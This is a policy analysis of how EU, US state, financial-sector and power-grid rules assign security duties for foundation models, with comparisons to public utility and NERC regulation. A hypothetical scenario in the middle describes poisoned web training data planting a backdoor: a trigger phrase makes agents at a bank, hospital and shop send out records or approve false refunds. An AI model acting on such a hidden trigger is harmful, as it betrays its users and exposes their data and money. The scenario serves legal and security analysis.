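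Whether this law covers a base model depends on how users get access to it. If a provider sells its own desktop assistant, the law covers the program and any remote processing that the provider designed and the program needs to work, which probably includes the hosted model behind the assistant. If another company's app sends requests to that model, the law covers the app but probably not the model, because the app's maker did not design it. The maker must still take care when choosing components from other firms. The law doesn't seem to cover a hosted model that customers can use only through a website or a programming interface.

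The law applies less clearly to open-weight models. It defines software as computer code, and a file of learned numbers does not fit that definition neatly. Even if model weights count as software, free software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. A company that sells a product containing Qwen or Llama would therefore carry most of the duties, even for flaws that it did not create and may be unable to fix.

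The AI Act has a similar arrangement for "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a loan. It explicitly requires the maker of a high-risk system to guard against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components, but gives the base model's provider only a general duty of adequate protection. If the provider can screen the data most cheaply, the explicit duty should fall on the provider instead. The high-risk duties are not in force yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

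### Published plans in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law on the most advanced models. Its main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised changes.

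SB 53 does not say how strong that protection must be. A company could promise SL5 security and break the law by delivering SL4, while a rival that promised SL2 and delivered it would comply. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. Publishing the plans still has some value, because customers, insurers and journalists can compare them, and a company with an obviously weak plan may lose business. This partly helps buyers who cannot judge security themselves, but only if the plans are specific enough to compare.

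Companies generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. Theft of the weights or unauthorised changes to them count as critical incidents only if they result in death or injury. A company could therefore have a leading model stolen without having to report it under this part of the law, whereas a signatory of the EU's Code would have five days to report the theft.

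New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law also applies to frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines in both states reach $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the threshold. In the worked model, if every breach also brought a $1 million fine, the provider's security budget would rise by only about $35,000. The effect on the provider's reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

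Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Outside auditors could discover that a company has not implemented most of the security measures it has documented, which no customer can do. How much the audits improve security will depend on what the auditors measure. If they only check whether a company follows its own plan, they will find violations of the plan but miss weaknesses in the plan itself.

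CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Lawmakers can agree on requiring a published plan more easily than on a security standard, because they don't have to decide how much security is enough or update the law when attackers find new methods. But the plans these laws require are mostly about catastrophes, such as attacks that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Even an excellent plan can therefore say little about the bank or clinic that depends on the company's model.

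### Federal law and pre-emption

No federal statute sets a security level for base models. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about its security, but its ability to do so depends on what the company promised.

Two bills in Congress would add federal rules. The Great American AI Act would require reports similar to those in California and New York and set up a system of independent audits under the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It would leave state laws such as SB 315 in place, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act would require safety frameworks and outside checks but override state safeguards, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.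 The organisation wants stronger rules and objects to overriding state safeguards.

Neither bill is law. Meanwhile, the federal government has opposed state rules, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. A presidential order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so companies have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### Suppliers that many banks share

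Financial supervisors check whether a bank can keep working if a supplier fails, while the AI laws are mainly concerned with whether a model is dangerous. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a firm can comply fully with such laws and still depend on one model provider, with no rehearsed way to manage without it.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must test their technology, report major incidents, and manage risks from outside suppliers. An AI system that supports a financial service counts as technology under these rules. DORA also lets supervisors directly inspect suppliers that they designate as critical because so many financial firms depend on them, and recommend changes. If a critical supplier refuses to cooperate, supervisors can fine it up to 1% of its average daily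 worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding, but national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the supplier.

The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with IBM, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg and several telecoms and data-centre companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it. Some of the listed companies, most prominently Google, build base models, but supervisors chose them for their general importance as technology suppliers. A bank that uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud gets some indirect protection because supervisors can examine how Microsoft runs the service, but they have no comparable power over how OpenAI screened the training data.

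Britain has a similar system. The Treasury can designate "critical third parties" whose failure would threaten the financial system, and the Bank of England and two other regulators then supervise them. The rules have existed since November 2024, but in July 2026 Shelby wrote that commentators still expected designations, including those of major AI and cloud companies. For AI security more generally, Britain relies on guidance such as the government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which is voluntary.

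These systems come closest to treating a shared supplier as a public concern, because they take into account how many firms depend on it. Their main weakness is that they grew out of worries about outages. Many banks measure resilience by how long a service can be down, but Shelby points out that an AI model can keep answering while its answers get worse, as with a credit model that is "continuously available and continuously wrong". A backdoored model is an extreme case of this problem. Supervisors also need to know which banks share a model, but the FSB found that financial firms do not classify such models consistently.

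| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | "Adequate" security | European Commission | In force, with fines possible since August |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | A set of security requirements | National authorities | Reporting duties in force, the rest from December 2027 |
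| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published plan | State attorney general | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A published plan | State authorities | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A published plan, with audits | Independent auditors from 2028 | From the start of 2027 |
| DORA | Financial firms and designated suppliers | Resilience for firms, oversight for suppliers | Financial supervisors | In force, with 19 suppliers on the first list |
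| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Resilience | Bank of England and two other regulators | Rules in force |

### A poisoned model at a bank, a hospital and a shop

Suppose that attackers plant poisoned pages on the public web, and a provider collects them as training data for a new hosted model with systemic risk under the AI Act. Whenever a message contains a certain phrase, an agent built on the model sends the records it can access to an outside address. In the EU, a bank uses such agents for customer service, a large hospital uses them for clinical notes and a small online clothes shop uses them for returns.

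The provider has the clearest duty to prevent this, under Article 55, but it may not have broken the law. If it followed the Code and checked its data for tampering, it could argue that its protection was adequate even though the check failed. Nobody has yet tested that argument in court.

The bank must manage the risk under DORA, and the hospital under NIS2, an EU law on the security of essential services. Neither can do much about a backdoor in someone else's model, which ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with AI supply chains. Regulated users are supposed to manage risks they may not know about, because suppliers withhold information or do not know either. The paper proposes sharing responsibility according to each company's knowledge and control. (Microsoft funded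 the research.) The bank and the hospital can still limit the damage by restricting which records the agent can see and where it can send them.

The shop has no comparable duty under a law for its sector. Like the other organisations, though, it must follow the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which requires it to protect its customers' personal data.

| Organisation | Main duty to prevent the failure | Report after records leak |
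|---|---|---|
| Provider | AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office, within 5 days under the Code for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Bank | DORA | Financial supervisor, within 24 hours of noticing a major incident |
| Hospital | NIS2 | National cybersecurity authority, first warning within 24 hours for a significant incident |
| Shop | GDPR, for personal data only | Data protection authority, within 72 hours unless the leak is unlikely to harm anyone |

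Suppose that the bank notices the leak first. It tells its supervisor within a day and presumably complains to the provider, which reports to the AI Office. The hospital and the shop may still know nothing. Under the GDPR, a provider that handles personal data on the shop's behalf must tell the shop about a leak without undue delay, but only once it learns that the shop's own data has leaked. If the attackers have so far used the trigger only on the bank, the provider has no clear duty under these laws to warn the shop that its agent has the same backdoor. A good provider would warn all its customers anyway or replace the model within hours, but one that feared lawsuits might prefer to investigate first.

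The shop is also in the weakest position if the attackers steal money instead of data, perhaps by making the agent approve false refunds. No law described here would clearly require the shop to report the theft, and the new product liability rules do not let companies claim compensation.

Under California's SB 53, a provider would probably not have to report an attack that only leaked records or stole money. Such an attack would hurt nobody, would not involve breaking into the provider's systems to change the weights, and would cause losses far below $1 billion. The provider would have to follow its published plan, but the plan might not cover poisoned web pages.

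The result in the EU also depends heavily on which model the three organisations use. If an open-weight model were more capable than the provider's model, the provider would be exempt from the Code's security commitment, including its check for tampered data. If training had taken fewer than 10²⁵ operations and the Commission had not designated the model, Article 55 would not apply. In that case, the bank and the hospital would have the same duties, but the AI Act would not require the provider, the only company able to keep the poisoned data out, to try to do so.

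## Is a model provider like a public utility?

The laws described so far mostly leave model providers free to choose their customers, prices and business partners. Some reformers would rather regulate them like electricity or railway companies. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water" (quoted in Sitaraman, 2026, *AI as a Public Utility*). Altman may only have meant that people will pay for intelligence according to how much they use. Public utility law involves much more than that, and it developed to address weak competition rather than weak security.

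### What utility law is for

Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, points out that American utility law once covered grain elevators, wharves and blacksmiths as well as railways, pipelines, telephones and banks. Other people needed these businesses to do their own work, and competition often protected those customers poorly. For example, a farmer with only one railway nearby had to pay its price or go without shipping the grain.

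The main aims of public utility law are fair prices, equal treatment and reliable service. It also encourages construction, because investors are more willing to fund a power station if they can expect a reasonable return, and a factory owner is more willing to build nearby if the power supply is dependable. Sitaraman's list of aims includes continuity of service but not protection from attackers.

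Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe the main tools:

- Price setting. A regulator limits what the company may charge, while allowing it a reasonable return on the capital it has invested.

- A duty to serve. The company must accept anyone who wants the service, with few exceptions.

- Non-discrimination. Similar customers get the same price and quality. Companies traditionally had to publish their prices and stick to them.

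- Separation of business lines. A US law of 1906 stopped railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they could not favour their own coal over a competitor's.

- Interconnection. Telephone companies must connect calls to each other's customers, and must let people keep their number when they switch.

### Do base models have the features of a utility?

There has never been a mechanical test for what counts as a utility. Sitaraman compares identifying a utility to spotting a family resemblance, and lists features that such businesses tend to share.

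Utilities are usually inputs to many other activities, and foundation models clearly are too. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) reports that about half the start-ups in two recent intakes at Y Combinator, a large start-up investor, were building AI applications, most of them on foundation models. Utilities are also often essential, but it is less clear that any particular model is. During the 19 days when Fable 5 was unavailable, Anthropic's customers could use older models, whereas a city could hardly manage that long without electricity.

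Utilities also tend to sell services rather than goods. This gives them power, because a customer cannot stockpile a service or buy it second-hand. A hosted model is a service, while an open-weight model is closer to a good, because it is a file that anyone can copy and keep. But businesses often pay another company to run the open-weight model for them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that these customers are buying a particular host's service, with its own speed, reliability and price. Still, a customer who dislikes one host can take the same model to another, which limits how badly any host can behave.

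The most disputed feature is natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. Suppose that training a model costs F dollars and serving each customer costs c dollars a year. For a firm with q customers,

average cost = F/q + c

If F is $1 billion, c is $1,000 and the market has a million customers, one firm can serve them all for $2,000 each. Four equal firms, each with its own model, would need $5,000 per customer. But if the market grows to 100 million customers, the figures are $1,010 and $1,040, and duplication hardly matters. (The figures are invented.)

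The number of companies the market can support depends on whether training costs or the market grows faster. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a summary of the two economists' work, reports their view that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer companies, though market growth offsets this. Their earlier Brookings paper, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, adds that one company can make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can make one each.

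So far the market looks more like an oligopoly of a few large firms. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,000 for five equal firms. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that this index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The Menlo Ventures estimates for late 2025 give an index of about 2,800. Both 2,086 and 2,800 are above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines.

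### The case that competition is working

A market can have few firms and still be contestable, meaning that the threat of losing customers to rivals or newcomers restrains the leaders. Falling prices suggest that the market for foundation models is contestable. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* documents a roughly 600-fold fall in the price of a token between 2020 and 2026. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models and companies changed frequently, and that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of similar ability.

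Customers have responded, at least on OpenRouter. Closed models handled about 80% of its traffic in mid-2025. By July 2026, the four leading American labs' closed models handled 23%, although their total use was growing, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Open models may also hold down prices for people who don't use them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek's prices have anchored those of other Chinese providers since early 2025.

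This is good evidence of rivalry, but much of it comes from one marketplace whose customers chose it partly because it makes switching easy. A hospital group with a long contract and a fine-tuned model may behave differently. Prices have also fallen unevenly. The price of economy models has halved about every 1.1 years, but the best models have not steadily become cheaper, and those that reason at length before answering cost 31.5 times as much on average as those that don't. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found almost no relation between a model's price and how much people use it. Customers continued to use closed models for valuable tasks and used open ones for cheap work in bulk.

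Another objection, from Ramzanali and Rajan, is that frequent changes of leader might produce a "serial monopoly", in which each company exploits its customers for the few months after a big release. This could happen, but a company that wants to keep its customers after losing the lead has a reason not to exploit them while it is ahead.

Network effects would make competition harder. A telephone becomes more useful as more people get one, but a hospital's note-taking assistant doesn't improve when a bank starts using the same model. Any network effect in base models is indirect. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the first company in a market collects data from its users, improves its model and so attracts more users. According to the summary of Korinek and Vipra's work, such effects are weaker than those of online platforms. The summary also describes another possible feedback loop, in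 which a lab uses its best internal model to build the next one faster, which could eventually leave one company far ahead. The turnover among leaders suggests that neither loop had given any company a lasting lead by 2025.

The evidence on switching costs is mixed. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that applications on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. But Demirer and colleagues, including Fradkin, later found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, and concluded that firms mostly try out other models rather than rely on several for long. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* warns that switching can become harder even while token prices fall, so a company could have ten cheap models to choose from and still need months of work to leave its current one.

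Interconnection is the part of the public utility comparison that fits model providers worst. Rival postal services have to exchange letters, but Claude and Gemini can each serve their own customers without being connected. The main exception is an outage, when customers benefit if another provider can take over their requests.

Overall, hosted models resemble railways more than telephones because they are expensive to build, useful to almost every industry, and open to competition among a few companies. The resemblance is close enough to take the tools of utility regulation seriously, but it doesn't show that all of them are needed.

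### What reformers would do to the model layer

Narechania and Sitaraman would apply non-discrimination and equal-access rules to base models and to the programming interfaces through which developers use them. They worry that a provider could otherwise copy a customer's product or favour its own. Their most prominent separation proposal would stop cloud companies, whose computers the models run on, from also selling models and applications. They generally prefer separation because checking whether a company owns a forbidden business is easier than proving that it slowed down a competitor's requests. In the talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali also treated the cloud as the more urgent economic problem, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google have roughly two-thirds of that market.

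They don't expect open models to make such rules unnecessary. Larger browsers, for example, copied many of Firefox's good ideas, and Firefox now trails them all. Open models also need cloud servers to reach many users, and the cloud companies sell competing models. But their article dates from 2024, and the growth of open models since then somewhat weakens this part of their argument.

In *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (Jacobin, 2025), Matt Huber and Holly Buck base their case on a comparison between AI and electricity. They want large AI systems "forced to provide reasonable rates and access" (quoted in Ramzanali and Rajan). Both systems are hugely expensive to build and have many uses, but the comparison is much weaker for distribution. A house normally has one power line, and a second would be wasteful, whereas a business can open accounts with three model providers in an afternoon and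 download a fourth model for free.

Cohen (2026), in *Public Utility for What?*, supports wider access to computing power but raises a more basic concern that utility law pays too little attention to how a system is built and what goes into it. Electricity regulators worried about whether everyone got power at a fair price, and largely let the companies decide whether to burn coal. Limits on pollution had to come from environmental law, and companies that had done well under the old rules were among the loudest opponents of change.

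Cohen's argument concerns training data that leads models to produce falsehoods and antisocial content, but it applies at least as well to security, because poisoned data is also a bad input. If a model has a backdoor, an equal-access rule gives everyone the same compromised model. Cohen would require providers to disclose where their data came from and how they structured it, which might also help inspectors trace poisoned documents. She also notes that the rules for keeping critical infrastructure running have always been separate from the public utility model.

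### Who pays for security

Price regulation could help with security because it settles who pays for it. In its traditional form, the regulator works out how much the company may collect from customers each year:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + r × B

Here B is the capital the company has invested and r is the permitted rate of return. If the regulator approves a security measure, its cost goes into the formula and customers pay for it through their bills.

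In the worked model of security spending, the best budget for everyone was $30.6 million a year more than the provider chose to spend. If that provider were a utility with 10,000 customers, the regulator could approve the extra spending and add $3,060 to each customer's annual bill, so the company would lose nothing by protecting people properly.

An ordinary provider can raise its prices too, but customers who cannot see the extra security may move to a rival that didn't pay for it. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* suggests that when cheap open models arrive, a closed provider does best to lower its prices for mid-range users, which makes it harder to recover a new cost from them. Users who value the model highly are likely to stay with premium products, so the provider could probably recover more of the cost from them.

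Cost recovery removes one reason to spend too little, but the company may still spend badly. If the regulator allows a 9% return and capital costs the company 7%, $100 million of new equipment earns its owners an extra $2 million a year. Better procedures for handling passwords might do more good, but the company would only recover what it spent on them. Some regulators instead fix a maximum price for several years and let the company keep whatever it saves. That encourages efficiency, but a company can also save money by neglecting security, and customers may not notice before the next price review.

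Setting prices for base models would be especially difficult. The price of an economy model halves every 1.1 years, so it would fall by about 47% during a year-long proceeding, and the regulator's decision would be based on outdated prices. It is also not obvious that customers are paying too much. Ramzanali and Rajan note that OpenAI and Anthropic have had net losses of billions of dollars, so a price that covered all their costs and a fair return might be higher than the current one.

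A minimum security standard for all providers would solve part of the payment problem without price regulation. If every provider had to spend the extra $30.6 million, none could undercut the others by skimping on security, and they could all pass on some of the cost to customers. Competition from models with free weights would still limit how much they could pass on. The standard might also make the market somewhat more concentrated, because a large provider could spread the cost over more customers than a small one.

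### What access rules do to dependence

In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a start-up with a popular coding assistant, five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic said it was saving capacity for lasting partnerships, and one of its founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Ramzanali and Rajan, who describe the episode, note that Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code. Some frustrated users left Windsurf, and OpenAI never completed the purchase.

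For Windsurf's users, this was much like an outage. Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a law that would forbid unjust discrimination between similar customers in price, speed, reliability and access to new versions. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) makes a similar proposal. Such a rule would improve security in one respect. If a provider fixed a flaw in its own chatbot, it could not make a small clinic wait months for the corrected model just because the clinic was a less valuable customer.

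Access rules may also increase the number of products that depend on one model, because developers whom the leading provider would have turned away can use its model instead of another company's. In the earlier example based on Nagaraj and Lee's analysis, if the number of dependent products rose from one thousand to two thousand, a break-in would have to cost about $90 million to deter a criminal, up from about $40 million. The draft law's ban on bundling would have the opposite effect, because developers could more easily choose a smaller provider's model. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

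A duty to serve everyone can also interfere with security. Providers sometimes release a powerful model to a few organisations first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and they close accounts that seem to be probing for jailbreaks. Under a neutrality law, a customer refused access could complain of discrimination. Ramzanali and Rajan intend an exception for fraud and security risks, but their draft provides only that the neutrality rule does not require a provider to prevent or respond to security incidents. Legislators would need to state clearly that a provider may cut off a suspicious customer.

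Emergency shutdowns conflict even more directly with the tradition of continuous service. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework from a Democratic member of Congress that is not yet a bill. It would let federal inspectors order a company to shut down an AI system. AI companies would also need a charter to operate, renewable every ten years. They could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and high-risk systems would have to pass federal tests before release.

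The tests could catch weaknesses that access rules would not address. But an attacker who gained control of the shutdown mechanism could stop every product that depended on a widely used model. After the order that took Fable 5 offline, Engine, a start-up advocacy group, argued in *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness* that small companies need to know their AI tools will remain available. A duty of continuous service would not have helped them, because the government ordered the interruption.

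### What easier switching does

Interoperability looks more promising for security. If models accepted requests in the same format, and customers could take their fine-tuning data and settings with them, a backup would be cheaper to maintain. The draft neutrality law would also ban charges for switching or for using several models at once.

Making it easier for customers to switch providers could also make providers more careful about security. In the worked model, if customers could leave so easily that a breach cost the provider $500 million instead of $200 million, the provider would roughly triple its extra spending on security. This incentive applies only to breaches that customers hear about.

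The common parts could become a new monoculture, as LiteLLM was for the applications that attackers reached through it. An agreed request format can avoid this problem, because several companies can write their own software for it.

Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest a riskier policy, which is to require competitors to use federated learning, in which each firm keeps its data on its own machines but helps to train a shared model. This would reduce the advantage of having the most data, but a single careless participant could poison the model that all the others use. To limit shared flaws, it would be better to make it easier to switch between models than to make competitors share one.

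Policies that only push down prices may also have a drawback. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one provider and two competing firms that fine-tune its model. Stronger price competition between the firms can reduce what they earn from improving their products, so they invest less in quality, and consumers gain only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Policies that strengthen competition on quality always benefit consumers in this model. The paper doesn't address security specifically, which is harder for buyers to judge than quality in general. Applied to security, its results suggest that publishing reliable information about how well each model is protected would be more useful than campaigning for lower prices.

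### Security can fail in a competitive market

In 2023, the Brookings paper recommended that competition authorities keep the market open and that regulators set quality standards, including for safety. It argued for standards because customers would have too little choice to discipline the providers of the best models. But the case for standards doesn't really depend on a lack of choice. Even customers with plenty of choice can't discipline a provider over weaknesses they can't see, and a breach can hurt people who never chose a provider.

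Suppose ten equal providers replace the single one in the worked example, each with a tenth of the customers and its own model to protect. A breach now costs the provider $20 million and everyone else $180 million. Counting both losses, the best extra security budget for each provider is √200 − 10, or about $4.1 million. But a provider that counts only its own loss spends nothing extra, because √20 is less than 10. Competition has made each breach smaller, but no provider has enough reason to prevent one.

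Splitting the market among ten providers also means paying for protection ten times. With the best security budgets, the total expected cost to everyone is about $183 million a year for ten providers and $79 million for one. These figures leave out the extra damage when everybody's products fail together, which could easily reverse the comparison. Still, breaking up a provider might not improve security, and could weaken it if the smaller companies were easier to attack.

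A provider can also overcharge without underspending on security. If a monopolist's contracts made it pay all $2 billion of the losses from a breach, it would choose the full $34.7 million security budget but could still charge far too much for its model. Its customers would have good reason to ask for price regulation, but not for a stricter security standard.

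## What can security rules for power grids and other critical sectors teach?

Electricity companies in the United States follow security rules that are separate from the regulation of their prices. A regulator can fine a company for leaving a former employee's access open even if it charges a fair price for power. These rules are a useful test of what a minimum security standard could do for foundation models, because electricity customers, like the models' users, depend on shared facilities whose protection they can't inspect.

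### How the grid's rules became compulsory

On 14 August 2003, several power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the lines, had failed earlier that afternoon, and its operators hadn't noticed. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. In its 2004 final report, the two countries' joint task force put the cost to the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

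The industry had set up a body called NERC after a blackout in 1965, and NERC had written voluntary reliability rules. The task force found that companies had broken several of them. It found no evidence of sabotage, but its first recommendation was to make the rules compulsory, with penalties.

Congress did this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which explicitly included cybersecurity. The Act splits the work between NERC (now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation) and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC):

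1. NERC drafts a standard, using specialists who come largely from the industry.

2. Utilities and other interested parties vote on the draft. It needs a two-thirds majority, weighted so that no one part of the industry dominates.

3. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It can order NERC to deal with a particular subject, but it can't write the standard itself.

4. NERC and its regional bodies audit companies and propose fines, which FERC can review. The maximum was originally $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have raised it above $1.5 million.

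Security rules for the power grid are meant to combine engineers' knowledge of how the grid works with a regulator's power to make them follow through. The first cybersecurity standards showed why both were needed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) wrote standards that let utilities use "reasonable business judgment" in deciding how to comply. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved them in Order No. 706 (2008) but told NERC to remove that phrase.

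### What a utility has to do

The cybersecurity standards first sort equipment by the damage its failure could do. They cover a computer if its loss or misuse could harm the grid's operation within 15 minutes. Initially, each utility used its own method to decide which of its assets were critical. In 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, told the industry that only 31% of the organisations answering a survey had identified even one. Companies had a reason not to find any, since those without critical assets escaped most of the requirements.

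Fixed criteria, which FERC approved in 2013, replaced the companies' own methods. They put equipment into three groups:

- High impact covers the largest control centres, which direct power across whole regions.

- Medium impact includes power stations of at least 1,500 megawatts and transmission equipment at 500 kilovolts or more.

- Low impact is everything else on the main grid. Local distribution networks, which carry power to homes, are outside the federal rules.

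High- and medium-impact systems must meet detailed requirements. The utility must check the criminal records of staff before giving them access, and remove that access within 24 hours when someone leaves. It must change default passwords. At least every 35 days it must look for new security updates, and it then has another 35 days to install them or make a plan to limit the risk. It must also rehearse its response to an attack and report a serious one within an hour of recognising it. Low-impact systems need only a much simpler plan.

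A supplier standard followed in October 2020. It requires each utility to have a plan for buying equipment and software that covers, for example, how vendors will report known weaknesses and how the utility will check that updates are genuine. The duty falls only on the utility, because the Act gives FERC authority over companies that own, operate or use the main grid, but not over the firms that sell them software. The standard does not even require utilities to renegotiate existing contracts.

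A rule that applied only to downstream developers would have the same problem. A bank could ask its model provider about the training data, but the provider might be large enough to refuse without worrying about losing the bank as a customer.

Auditors visit the companies with the most important control functions at least every three years. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations at a utility that press reports identified as Duke Energy. The penalty was roughly 0.04% of Duke's annual revenue, so the repairs and the embarrassment may have mattered more than the money. An earlier penalty of $2.7 million followed a contractor's mistake that left records of a utility's equipment open on the internet for 70 days.

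### Whether the grid became more secure

There seems to be no good public measurement of how much the standards reduced the risk. No known cyberattack has caused a blackout in North America, whereas attackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. This difference is weak evidence that the standards work, because Ukraine was also facing a hostile Russia and an American blackout could bring retaliation.

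The violations that auditors keep finding suggest that the standards made utilities take basic precautions that some would otherwise have skipped. An attack in March 2019 suggests where the rules fall short. The attacker used a known flaw in firewalls to interrupt communications between a renewable energy company and its sites in the western United States for up to five minutes at a time, though no power was lost. According to NERC's account of the lessons, the affected control centre and sites were in the low-impact group, where the rule on installing updates doesn't apply.

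A more serious gap is that the thresholds do not account for many small failures at once. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2019 that FERC had approved them without evaluating a coordinated attack on many sites. If 20 power stations of 1,400 megawatts each used the same control software, none would reach the 1,500-megawatt threshold, but one flaw could shut down 28,000 megawatts, almost half of what the grid lost in 2003. NERC later recognised the danger in its own review, which led to proposals for stronger controls on low-impact systems.

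Rules for base models could easily have the same gap if a regulator judged each clinic's assistant by the harm it could do alone. The regulator should instead base the threshold on the number of products that depend on a model.

In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, attackers put malicious code into an official update of network software. About a quarter of the utilities that answered NERC's questions had installed the compromised version. The update carried a valid digital signature, so checking that it came from SolarWinds would not have revealed the malicious code. A digital fingerprint on a base model has the same limit. It can confirm that nobody altered the file after release, but not that the provider's training data was clean.

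Utilities have long complained that the standards reward paperwork. Under the early versions, a missing log entry was a violation even if nothing insecure had happened, so employees might spend time on documentation instead of looking for intruders. In 2013, NERC tried to soften 17 requirements by letting companies "identify, assess, and correct" their own deficiencies. FERC thought this wording was too vague to enforce, and NERC removed it.

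An auditor can check a date in a log much more easily than the quality of a company's defences, so enforceable rules tend to focus on record-keeping. But a rule that trusts companies to find and fix their own problems is hard to distinguish from a voluntary one. Independent testers who attack a company's systems with its permission would probably assess security better than either kind of rule, though a failed attack shows only that those testers didn't get in.

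### Water systems without equivalent rules

American water systems have no equivalent of NERC. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, prepare an emergency plan, and certify every five years that they have done both. The law does not list controls that every system must have.

In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states sued, with support from two water industry associations, and a court suspended the requirement. The EPA withdrew it that October. A month later, hackers linked to Iran broke into controllers at several water systems, many of which still used the manufacturer's default password. Power grid rules require operators to change such passwords on high- and medium-impact equipment.

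The EPA reported in 2024 that more than 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected were violating basic requirements of the 2018 law. Its inspector general found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 systems serving about 26.6 million people. Neither report gives comparable results for the power grid.

The contrast also doesn't prove that mandatory rules made the difference, because many water utilities are small public bodies with no full-time security staff, while large electricity companies have money and specialists. The contrast does suggest that a legal duty can change little if nobody has the authority or staff to enforce it. The American Water Works Association, one of the associations that fought the EPA's requirement, supported a 2024 bill for a body modelled on NERC. It apparently preferred standards that the industry helped to write.

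Some famous cases are weaker evidence than they look. The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, an early 2024 article, says that in 2021 intruders raised the level of sodium hydroxide in the water in Oldsmar, Florida, to a toxic 11,100 parts per million. But the FBI could not confirm that there had been an intrusion, and a former city manager said an employee had probably made a mistake.

### RAND's study of security rules

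In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) looked for lessons in case studies of seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed specialists from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and reviewed the literature. All seven regimes were founded on the belief that market forces would not produce enough security.

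Mitch and colleagues found four elements that a regime needs:

- leadership and institutions with enough authority, money and expertise

- security requirements that make clear what companies must protect and how

- ways to verify compliance, such as audits and incident reports

- means of enforcement, from fines to withdrawing a benefit that the company had received.

Regimes that were weak in any of these had less consistent compliance. The water sector lacks most of them. Nuclear power has an unusually strong form of the last, because a plant can't operate without a licence that the regulator can suspend. The first can also lapse, as it did for the main federal security programme for chemical plants in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew the programme's legal authority.

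The study also recommends matching requirements to each company's risk and capacity, and consulting the people those requirements affect. It then outlines three regimes for developers of advanced AI.

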